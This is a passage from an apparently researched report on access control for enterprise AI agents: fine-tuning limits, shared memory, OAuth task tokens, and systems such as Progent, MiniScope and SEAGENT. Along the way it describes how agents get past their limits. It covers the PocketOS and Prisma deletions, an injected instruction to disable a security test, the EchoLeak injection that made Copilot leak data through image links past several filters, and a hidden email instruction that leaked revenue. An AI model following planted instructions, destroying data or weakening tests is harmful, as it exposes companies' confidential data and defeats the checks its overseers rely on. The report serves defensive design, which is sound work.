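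One standard defence, differential privacy, adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the trained model. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this works poorly for company secrets. Hundreds of related documents may discuss the same planned merger, and hiding the whole group takes so much noise that the model stops being useful.

Instead, they propose a strict rule that lets a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. The company then has to choose a set of documents and a set of people such that every person can read every document. Adding documents usually reduces the number of people who qualify. One way to choose is to maximize the number of documents multiplied by the number of people. Suppose 500 employees can all read 1,000 documents, and 150 engineers among them can read another 4,000. A model for everyone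 scores 1,000 × 500 = 500,000, while a model for the engineers scores 5,000 × 150 = 750,000. By this measure, the company would choose the model for the engineers, and the other 350 employees couldn't use it.

Finding the best combination is computationally hard in general, so Bhatt and colleagues start from each distinct list of readers in the company and expand from those lists. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data. Bhatt and colleagues don't report measurements of how useful the resulting models are, and they leave the handling of permission changes to later work. Under a strict reading of the rule, an engineer who loses access to one of the 5,000 documents also loses access to the model.

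In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tried to make restricted data removable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text, then trained a separate module on each of seven datasets that stood in for private data, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. They kept the public model's weights frozen while training each module, so nothing from a restricted dataset could spread into the shared parts. A router then chose which modules to use for each piece of text. Removing a module removes everything the system learned from its dataset, and the seven modules allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations of access without training 128 models.

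The full system raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4, a gain of about 24%, although Shi and colleagues' headline figure is 41%. When they removed the news module, performance on news writing fell and other tasks hardly changed. Keeping the data apart did lower overall performance. In a smaller comparison with three added datasets, the modular system scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together, using about twice the computing power, scored 51.5.

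Shi and colleagues also tested whether someone could extract the training documents, by giving the system the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset. With the mathematics module included, the system reproduced what followed almost exactly for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the dataset. A company would therefore still have to restrict each module to people who may read the whole dataset it was trained on. This works well for a department's archive but badly for a shared drive where every folder has different readers.

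According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), a Danish project has based its architecture on FlexOlmo so that institutions can contribute to a model without pooling sensitive data. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues produce removable modules in a single training run. Supporting five levels of access this way took a fifth as much training as building five separate models. They focus mainly on dangerous knowledge, such as virology, but also used the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for a company's private code.

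### Shared memory

Some assistants save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. When a team shares an assistant, something a manager tells it may later appear in an answer to a contractor.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of 164 requests that the system should have refused. Search by meaning leaked memories in 43.9% of them, and fetching a memory by its identifier with an organisation-wide key succeeded in all 164. The search also missed 4 of the 28 memories that the requester was entitled to see. *AIM* (2026) describes a design that enforces access in the search index, so one user's search cannot return another user's private memories. This is the same remedy as for documents, but it depends on the system correctly identifying which memories are private, and people seldom label what they say in conversation.

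*GateMem* (2026) measures how much such limits reduce usefulness. It has 91 long simulated histories, set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, and 2,218 test questions. Some questions come from people entitled to an answer and others from people who should get a refusal or a partial answer. The table shows GPT-5.4's results with the full history in its input, with ordinary retrieval, and with retrieval that takes account of the requester and the access rules.

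| Setting and method | Legitimate questions answered properly | Access rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| Office, full history | 89.6% | 33.9% |
| Office, ordinary retrieval | 74.0% | 29.8% |
| Office, permission-aware retrieval | 76.0% | 19.9% |
| Medical, full history | 91.4% | 10.4% |
| Medical, ordinary retrieval | 64.8% | 25.0% |
| Medical, permission-aware retrieval | 37.1% | 10.9% |

In the office setting, permission-aware retrieval reduced violations and was slightly more useful than ordinary retrieval. In the medical setting, it cut violations by more than half but also lost over 40% of the useful answers. One assistant using it wrongly told a pharmacist that they had no access to a medication list. Giving the assistant the full history worked much better in the medical setting, probably because a few retrieved passages can leave out the facts that determine who may know what. It still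 broke the rules in about one in ten medical cases and one in three office cases. None of these methods would be acceptable as the only protection for patient records.

### When the reader is authorised and the data still leaves

Read permissions control what enters the model's input, but not where the output goes. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for email, documents and meetings, could read only what the employee using it could read. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how an outsider could still have stolen a company's data by sending one email.

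The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, its search could bring up the email along with confidential material. Following the instructions, Copilot would put some of that material into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past a prompt injection detector, a filter that removed outside links, and a restriction on which sites the software could contact. It got around the site restriction by going through one of Microsoft's own services.

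Aim Security found the flaw and reported it privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft began removing some kinds of links and embedded images from incoming outside content. It also reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain situations. Keeping those messages away gives stronger protection, but it would make the assistant almost useless to someone like Priya, whose work consists of outside messages.

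Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack that even a careful human check misses. Bob, an outsider, emails Alice to arrange a meeting and hides in the email an instruction for her AI assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose that number as the date. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the platform check the permissions of everyone who will receive the output. Bob isn't allowed to read the revenue file, so the assistant could not use it in a reply to him unless Alice agreed. Asking Alice about the file is far more likely to expose the trick than asking her to approve the draft.

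This rule would limit Priya too. Harlow can't open the internal case notes, so Priya would have to approve their use before the assistant could draft a reply from them. The rule might not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was asking a question for their own use and the attacker was not a recipient. Preventing that attack also requires controlling outbound traffic, including requests for images that a chat window loads automatically.

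### What the usual controls cost

Companies commonly add other controls to ordinary permissions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that protections for retrieval commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. These losses differ by control, and few companies have published measurements of them.

Confidentiality labels are tags, such as "Confidential", that stay attached to a file or email. A data-loss-prevention policy can then block an assistant from using labelled items. On 21 January 2026, customers first reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails anyway. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, in which the company blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential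 user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft has deployed a fix, and notes that sent messages may include the incoming emails they answer.

The bug was less serious than some headlines suggested. In a statement carried by the radio station WFMD, Microsoft said the affected emails were ones the user had written, in the user's own folders. If so, nobody gained access to a colleague's mail. But companies had used labels to keep such messages out of the assistant, and for a time the labels had no effect in two of the folders most likely to hold sensitive writing. Even when labels work, they protect only what somebody has labelled, and they can stop an assistant from helping people with documents they are allowed to read.

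Restricted search limits the assistant to a list of sites or folders that somebody has checked. It quickly contains oversharing while the company corrects its permissions, and it would keep Priya away from the bank details export. But the assistant can't find anything outside the list, including last week's case notes if nobody has added their folder. It may then answer from an outdated help page without any sign that something better exists.

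Row-level rules in a database let two employees run the same query and each receive only the records they are allowed to see. The rules are precise, and the database enforces them whatever the model writes. The main danger is a misleading total. If Priya may see only northern customers and asks how many invoices failed last week, the database will count only the northern ones, and the model may present that number as the company's total. The platform should tell both Priya and the model that the result is partial.

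Redaction replaces sensitive details, such as names and account numbers, before the text reaches the model. It suits work that doesn't depend on those details, such as finding common complaints in a thousand support cases. Priya's agent does need them, because it can't match a failed invoice to a payment if both account numbers have become "[MASK]". *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) notes that masking training data removes context and can make a model less accurate. It instead proposes training one add-on module on the original data and another on a masked version, with a secret key in the request determining which one is used. This spares authorised users the loss of accuracy, but anyone who steals the key gets the same access until the company revokes it.

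## How does a platform limit the actions an agent can take?

Read permissions limit what an agent can learn, but an agent can also change records, send messages and put code into production. To limit those actions, a platform has to establish who asked for the work, which program is doing it and what the request covers. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a parser bug in a private code repository. The agent may read the code, run company-approved tests and open a draft pull request, which proposes a change for colleagues to review. It may not merge the change into the main version of the code or put it into production.

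### From request to action

A secure version of this task involves five steps. OpenAI describes most of them, and so does *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because one of the draft's six authors works at OpenAI.

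Developers sign in through the company's single sign-on, as they do for email. This keeps strangers and former employees from giving the agent work. It also lets investigators trace a bad change to the person who requested it, not just to the agent.

The agent's runtime, the running program that carries out the agent's work on a laptop or a server, then proves its own identity. An identity service checks evidence such as which software is running and where, then issues a credential tied to a secret cryptographic key. Kasselman and colleagues require the key because any program could send the coding agent's name. If a platform skips this step, the system that hosts the code can't distinguish the approved agent from a malicious program that has stolen Marta's sign-in.

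A common shortcut is a static API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it until somebody cancels it. Kasselman and colleagues call this an antipattern because such keys don't identify their holder, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. The token in the PocketOS incident had the same weakness. Railway could tell that the token was valid, but not that an agent was using it for something Crane hadn't intended.

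Next, the platform creates a task token, a record that links Marta, the runtime, the purpose of the work and its limits. For the parser bug, the limits might be reading one repository, running its approved tests and opening a draft pull request. Without a task token, the agent would have all its permissions on every job. Somebody still has to turn "fix the parser bug" into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues' draft doesn't cover this step. A company can write the lists in advance for common jobs or generate one for each request.

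The harness exchanges the task token for a narrower credential that works only on the code host, for perhaps ten minutes. Under OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password, the credential can specify the user, the agent, the system that should accept it, the permitted actions and the expiry time. Anyone who steals it can't use it to open the customer database, and it soon expires. Without the exchange, every service involved in the task would handle the same powerful token, and any of them could leak it.

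Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file and uses it to submit a payment for a larger amount. Their remedy is a transaction token, which is tied to the details of one operation and stops working if anyone changes the amount. They also insist that the model never see a credential, because a hidden instruction could make it reveal one.

Short-lived credentials protect against theft much better than against mistakes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a ten-minute token with the same permissions would not have prevented it. A company also needs a way to stop an agent in an emergency, which requires both ending its task and revoking its credentials. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave its tokens valid elsewhere, and that revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way.

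In the last step, the code host runs its own checks on the request. It verifies that the credential is genuine, current and meant for this system, then checks whether Marta and the agent are both allowed to take this action. Microsoft advises every system to repeat such checks on each call, because a system that relies on earlier checks becomes the least secure part. If the code host relied on the platform's decision, a bug in the platform alone could let an agent merge code.

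Even when all five steps work, they can allow an action that an outsider planned. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes the authority behind an action from the origin of the text that prompted it. Tokens record the authority. If a comment in Marta's repository tricks the agent into writing a subtly bad fix, every check will pass, because she authorised the agent to write a fix.

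### Whose permissions does the agent use?

An agent can use an employee's full access, work through a shared service account, or have its own identity and act with authority the employee delegates to it. Suppose an employee, Marta, can read 40 repositories and merge changes into 6. A shared service account can read 200 and merge into 30, because a dozen teams have each added the access they needed to it. The coding agent's own identity can read the same 200 but can't merge into any of them.

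| Arrangement | Can read | Can merge into | Name in the code host's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's full access | 40 repositories | 6 repositories | Marta |
| Shared service account | 200 repositories | 30 repositories | The service account |
| Own identity, delegated authority | 1 repository | None | Marta, the agent and the task |

The last row is so narrow because the agent can take an action only if Marta and the agent are both permitted to take it and the task allows it. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* recommends checking the user's and the agent's permissions together in this way. Okta sells identity software, so it benefits if companies give every agent an identity.

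Letting the agent borrow the employee's access is the easiest arrangement to set up, and Sierra uses it for work an employee is steering. The agent can't do anything the employee couldn't. But Marta's permissions cover her whole job, so an instruction hidden in one file could affect all 40 repositories. The log would also show her name whether she or the agent made a change.

A shared service account is worse in most respects. It lets Marta use the agent to read 160 repositories she can't open herself, which makes the agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. If somebody steals the account's credential, revoking it stops every agent that depends on it. But a service account is reasonable for a scheduled job with no employee present, as long as no other job shares it.

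Giving the agent its own identity takes more work. Older systems may not accept the new credentials, and Okta concedes that removing all standing access may require changes to a company's architecture. Microsoft suggests keeping the agent's identity the same across tasks and having any extra permissions expire when the work ends.

A company should write down which arrangement it chooses. Microsoft warns that teams often can't say whether an agent acts as itself, as a user or as a mixture of the two. After an incident, their logs may show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

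### Approving a service and approving its actions

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to software. A company runs an MCP server for, say, its ticket system. The server lists each tool with a description and the inputs it needs. Any compatible harness can use this list, so programmers don't have to write a separate connection for every agent. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that took actions.

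MCP makes tools easy to connect, but the company still has to decide which ones to allow. It can keep a registry, a list of approved tools that records who is responsible for each, what it should do and which agents may use it. A gateway can then refuse calls to tools that aren't in the registry, so that a tool doesn't become part of production just because an agent discovered it.

The registry should list actions as well as services. A ticket system may let an agent search tickets, change them, send messages to customers and administer other people's accounts, and these actions carry very different risks. Someone who approved Cloudflare's 13 servers by name would be approving more than 182 tools, probably without reading most of the list.

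A connector's list of actions can also change after approval. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector, and recommends blocking the new action until someone reviews it. A gateway can easily do this if it stores the approved list and compares it with the current one, but a gateway that checks only the server's name would let the new action through.

Permissions also grow because the work changes. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role to find problems. The team later wants the agent to fix them too, and grants it broader permissions than the job needs instead of rethinking the role. Microsoft recommends separate roles, or separate tools, for reading and writing. The agent could then investigate with read access and get write access only for the repair, with extra approval for severe actions such as deletion.

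### Two safe tools can be unsafe together

An agent that has one tool for reading customer records and another for emailing outsiders can leak the records, even though each tool works as intended and may have passed its own review. Either tool is fairly safe if the agent can't both access confidential information and send it out. OpenAI gives another example, a shell combined with unrestricted egress. A shell runs any command the agent types, so the agent could use it to contact a service directly and bypass the gateway.

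OpenAI therefore recommends testing combinations of tools as well as single tools. Cloudflare's 182 tools make 16,471 pairs, too many for reviewers to study individually, and some dangerous sequences need three tools or more. Reviewers could instead sort tools by their effects, such as reading confidential data, taking in text from outsiders and sending information out. A single rule could then cover hundreds of pairs, for instance by blocking messages to outsiders once a task has read confidential data.

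To apply that rule, the gateway has to keep a record of what the agent did earlier in the task. The rule would also stop Priya's support agent from answering customers, since the agent reads their records first. She would need an exception that let the agent reply only to the customer whose case was open.

The same problem arises when an agent repeats one permitted action. It may be fine for an agent to read one customer's record, but not to read every customer's record in an afternoon. Surapani and colleagues name two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization: limits on the cumulative effect of repeated actions, and enforcement while the agent is running.

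### Five levels of access

A platform can narrow an agent's access at five levels: the tools available to it, its individual calls, the arguments in each call, the data each call returns, and the work it delegates to other agents. Arguments are the details sent with a call, such as which file to change. The table applies the five levels to Marta's coding agent.

| Level | Rule for the coding agent | What could still go wrong |
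|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Show tools for reading code, running tests and opening draft pull requests | The agent finds another route, such as a shell |
| Individual calls | Check each call against the task, and refuse all calls once the task ends | A permitted call contains a harmful detail |
| Arguments | Accept only this repository and approved packages, and protect the security tests | The agent writes a bad fix in a permitted file |
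| Returned data | Return only this repository's code, with passwords removed from test logs | The code contains hidden instructions |
| Delegation | Give any helper agent read access only | The helper has broader permissions of its own |

Hiding a tool from an agent is easy and useful. The agents in ToolPrivBench often turned to broad tools after narrow ones failed, which they couldn't have done if the broad tools had been missing from their list. But hiding a merge tool doesn't remove the agent's permission to merge code. The code host must also reject merges from that agent, in case the agent finds a shell or a stray access token.

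Checking each call lets the platform respond to changes during a task. If the security team revokes the agent's access halfway through, the next call fails. Surapani and colleagues treat each call as the point where authorization should happen, because a broad decision at the start can't account for what the agent reads or does later.

Rules about arguments can catch mistakes that aren't apparent from a tool's name. For example, a rule that rejected the live database's address would have prevented the Prisma accident. But these rules take the most work to write, because somebody has to know what every argument does. OpenAI suggests placing limits close to where an action takes effect, so that the payment system enforces the maximum payment and the repository protects its own tests.

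Limits on returned data matter because whatever a tool returns enters the model's input. Suppose a test fails and prints a database password in its log. If the tool returns the whole log, the agent receives a credential that nobody meant to give it. The names of the failed tests and the relevant error lines would usually be enough for the agent to fix a parser, so the tool could return only those.

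Delegation can undo the limits set at the other four levels. Marta's agent can't merge code, but it might ask a release agent that can. If the release agent checks only its own permissions, it will merge the change. Authority should therefore never increase at a handover, and the release agent should receive a token that still names Marta and the limits of her original request. Kasselman and colleagues object to tools that forward the token they received, because this makes the token easier to steal. The tool should exchange that token for a new one that is valid only for the next system.

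OpenAI tests the coding agent's limits with an attack in which the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. If the agent obeys, the company's package rules block the installation, and the repository's protections block the change to the test. Egress controls restrict where the agent can send data or fetch software, and logs record the attempt. The agent can't merge its changes, so they can't reach production on their own.

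OpenAI acknowledges that the agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, and a reviewer could miss a well-hidden flaw. The proposal can also have effects before anyone reads it. At many companies, opening a pull request automatically starts a program that builds and tests the new code. If that program holds credentials for production, harmful code in the proposal could use them. Allowing an agent to propose changes but not merge them is therefore an effective limit only if the systems that handle proposals also have narrow access.

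None of this advice includes a measurement of how many incidents it prevents. The reasons for it are strong, and the PocketOS and Prisma cases fit them, but a platform's owner can't tell how much safety a fourth or fifth level adds. The extra rules will sometimes block legitimate work. OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception, which should make bad rules easier to find.

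### Which parts are already standards?

OAuth 2.0 and its method for exchanging tokens are well-established IETF specifications that predate today's agents. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. They advise US agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The guidelines cover cloud systems in general.

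Specifications written for agents are still drafts. Kasselman and colleagues released the latest version of theirs in July 2026, and by 9 September an IETF working group had adopted the document and replaced it with its own draft. The group has agreed to develop the text, but the content can still change. The July version was intended as an "informational" document, so publication wouldn't have made it an internet standard. Some components it relies on are also unfinished, including one method for an agent to prove that it holds its key.

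NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's related publications have mostly gathered opinions and set out principles. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that existing security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

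In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre made a more specific proposal, a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). The draft drew over 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a November conference session that still described the project as "planned". In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post that doesn't set a standard.

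OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, ranked ten risks for agents (OWASP, 2025), including tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges. In September 2026, it updated its separate list for applications built on language models, using thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion (OWASP, 2026). "Excessive agency", the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth place to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts it behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Both lists are finished and useful for checking a design, but they don't specify how systems should exchange tokens.

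OWASP has also accepted a donated document, the Agent Control Standard, on enforcing limits while an agent runs. The word "Standard" in its name doesn't mean that a body such as the IETF has approved it. A company can build on OAuth now, but it should expect to revise anything that depends on the agent drafts.

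## Can access be fitted to each task automatically?

Nobody can write a permission list like the one for Marta's parser job for every request staff will type, so many agents have a fixed role broad enough for anything they might have to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which make changes, in every repository its user can open. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. A token that could only read that repository would be much safer, but the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

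The same action can be right for one request and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. One skill examines a code repository, collects details of the user's computer and sends a report to an outside address. This is appropriate if the user asked for the report to go there, but it leaks data if the user wanted a private summary. Of 68,312 public skills, 6,590 took actions that went beyond at least one of their intended tasks. Wu and colleagues rewrote skills so that such actions ran only when the task called for them. This cut excess actions by 88.56%, and the agent still finished every task in the evaluation.

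*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a 2026 audit of common frameworks for building agents, found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorised. Several research systems try to add that check by using the task to work out what the agent should be allowed to do.

### Rules for every call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the agent's access rules. The model works from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. Each rule names a tool and restricts its arguments. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A company can add permanent rules of its own, which take priority.

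Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting a message. Once the agent finds that the name is "alice", the model narrows the last rule to "allow a Slack message when the recipient is alice". One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent refuses the forwarding call and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary.

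The to-do list and the attack are hard to tell apart because both arrive as text returned by a tool and both ask for new permissions. Progent therefore compares the calls a new policy would allow with those the current policy allows. If the new policy allows no additional calls, it is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. If it allows even one additional call, it is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that can settle logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison, so an attacker who fools the policy-writing model can't pass off an expansion as a narrowing.

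*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a March 2026 analysis, warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent to relax its rules. The solver can flag the change but can't determine whether it is wise. In the Slack example, somebody has to approve posting messages before the agent knows who will receive them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with attacks hidden in the data. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent. The researchers automatically approved every expansion of access to imitate a careless user, so the approval step contributed little to the low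 attack rates. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of later updates were expansions, and careful human review of the initial policy and those expansions reduced the rate to zero.

The AgentDojo tests also always let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools, so they show little about limiting what an agent can read. On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to spot these without knowing which tools to trust. A registry of approved tools would provide that information.

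### The smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates an agent's permissions instead of asking a model to choose them. Services such as Gmail and Slack already publish lists of permissions, called scopes, and the calls each one allows. MiniScope takes the agent's plan, finds the smallest set of scopes that covers it and asks the user to grant any that are missing. It then checks each call and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

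Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always grant the least access overall, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one scope can permit the same call for 24 of the 37 available calls. Suppose a plan needs two calls. Scope A allows the first call and four others, scope B allows the second and a different four, and scope C allows both and five others. A and B are the narrowest choices for the individual calls, but together they allow ten calls, while C allows seven.

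MiniScope therefore compares whole sets. Let *xₛ* be 1 if the user grants scope *s* and 0 if not, and let *cost(s)* be the number of calls the scope allows. The solver minimises

Σ *cost(s)* · *xₛ*

while making sure that at least one granted scope permits each call in the plan.

Counting calls is a crude way to measure danger, because it ranks a scope with three calls, one of which deletes mail, as safer than a scope with five harmless calls that read it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, an October 2026 paper, notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. Two sets of permissions can both be minimal, meaning that the task would fail if any permission were removed, without one containing the other. Someone then has to decide which set could do more harm.

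In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. MiniScope first requests read-only access. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, so the agent's revised plan needs permission to send and delete mail. The user sees a request for full access to Gmail and refuses. The refusal defeats the attack, but the reply is never sent. If the hidden instruction had been to send the reply to a stranger, an ordinary permission to send email would have allowed it.

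The evaluation compared MiniScope's solver with five language models on computer-generated requests for ten real applications. The commercial models chose the smallest set of permissions 70–83% of the time, and the open models did so 20–34% of the time. No model could score higher than the solver, because the solver's own answer defined the smallest set. A more useful finding is that the solver added only 1–6% to the running time. The evaluation also found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more access than their tools needed. For example, the tools in ChatGPT's Gmail connector could only read emails, but the connector requested permissions that also covered changing and deleting them.

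Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope, and the rate of confirmation requests ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on how the simulated user answered them. The researchers did not test how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks agents complete with it.

The language models' mistakes matter for Progent too, since it relies on a model to determine what a task needs. *Do coding agents understand least-privilege authorization?*, a 2026 study cited in *CreepScope* (2026), examines the same question for programming. The needs of programming tasks may well be harder to predict than those of calendar requests, because an agent often has to read several files before it can identify which one to change.

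### Where the information came from

Progent and MiniScope mainly check what a call would do. SEAGENT, which Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, also checks what led to the call. Every agent, tool and document database has fixed security labels. SEAGENT records how information moves between them and applies a set of rules to that route to allow the next action, block it or ask the user. The platform's owners set the labels and rules, and the agent can't change them.

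Ji and colleagues describe a smart home where guests can leave messages for the owner, and the agent that reads them out can also open the front door. A suitable rule would require the owner's approval whenever a guest's message leads the agent to try to open the door. This rule works however cleverly the guest words the message, and nobody has to guess what the owner wanted. But it also delays a genuine request from a plumber waiting outside.

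No attack succeeded against SEAGENT on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another test of hidden instructions. On two other benchmarks of ordinary work, Ji and colleagues found that it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent and raised few false alarms in most scenarios. IsolateGPT, an earlier system, completed up to 34% fewer tasks, with false alarms in up to 20% of cases on work that needed several tools. SEAGENT's results are strong, but the attacks and the ordinary work came from different tests, so it is unclear how well one set of rules would suit work like Priya's.

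Other systems change which tools the agent can see. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that hides a risky tool until the agent needs it and a trusted source has confirmed that its use is authorised. For example, an email tool might appear only after somebody confirms the recipient. The protection fails if an attacker can forge that confirmation. AgenTRIM (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) audits an agent's tools in advance and then limits access at each step. It treats too little access as a fault, as well as too much, because an agent without the right tools can't finish its task.

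### Checking the exact request

A permission to transfer money usually doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. With OAuth, a bank learns that an agent may make transfers, but not that the user asked it to send $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system that sends the user's request to each service involved. Each service uses its own language model to work out which call to expect.

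For example, a user asks an agent to pay Citi a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account. Chase expects a transfer to Citi for the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a transfer of $100. It asks the user before sending $101, or before sending $100 to anyone else.

PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in the test and blocked all 634 altered calls. It could also save users a lot of checking, since 26 of the tasks needed at least five calls, often with intermediate amounts the user had never seen. But every service has to run a language model that translates requests correctly. Sharma and colleagues also assume that requests are unambiguous and that users review them carefully before submitting. A company could more easily build PAuth into its own systems than persuade all its suppliers to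 adopt it.

### Letting the agent plan around privilege

In most of these systems, an agent learns of a limit by hitting it. Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, would show the agent in advance how much of its budget each permission uses. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more within limits set by its owner. Extra permissions expire, and holding them uses up the budget, which refills over time. The agent can save budget by choosing a plan that needs less access or returning a permission early. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the limits, so the agent can't exceed its budget even if it ignores the amounts it is shown.

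In the suggested scale, permission to read has a power of 1, permission to write 3 and permission to administer 9. The cost also rises as the agent approaches a ceiling, a combination of access that the organisation's security team has forbidden. One such combination has three parts: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate outside. If φ is the fraction of the combination already present, the cost is multiplied by

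*s* = 1 / (1 − φ).

With one of the three parts present, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, so the program refuses the request. Giving a permission back doesn't reset this calculation, because the agent may still have the data in its context.

This would stop a reported attack in which instructions in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. It could also stop Priya's agent from answering customers, since that task involves all three parts. Either she would then have to send the replies herself, or the company would have to label some of the information harmless.

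Charging for access is an older idea. A 2004 report for the US intelligence community proposed risk tokens that employees would spend on access to documents. Employees might save tokens to avoid an audit, but an agent has no such motive, so its planning software has to make it favour options that use fewer tokens. The label experiment by Parkinson and colleagues suggests that showing an agent the cost isn't enough, since labels often delayed the use of broad tools without preventing it. It is still unclear how well elastic least privilege works in practice, but its expiry dates address a problem that checking individual calls can miss. *CreepScope* notes that authorising each action correctly is different from maintaining least privilege over the whole life of a permission.

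### Agents that are safe alone but not together

Agents that each have sensible limits can still be dangerous as a group. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) analyses this using an invented company. One agent requests access to a restricted release and writes the supporting evidence to a shared queue. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to approve the request. The first agent can't approve its own request and the second can't open the release, so both might pass an ordinary permission review. But an attacker who controls the first agent can write misleading evidence, get the second agent's approval and then open the release.

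Parisel's July 2026 analysis looks for such routes by drawing a graph of the company's agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if they can message each other directly, and if their combined access spans a wide enough part of the company. The span between two resources is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

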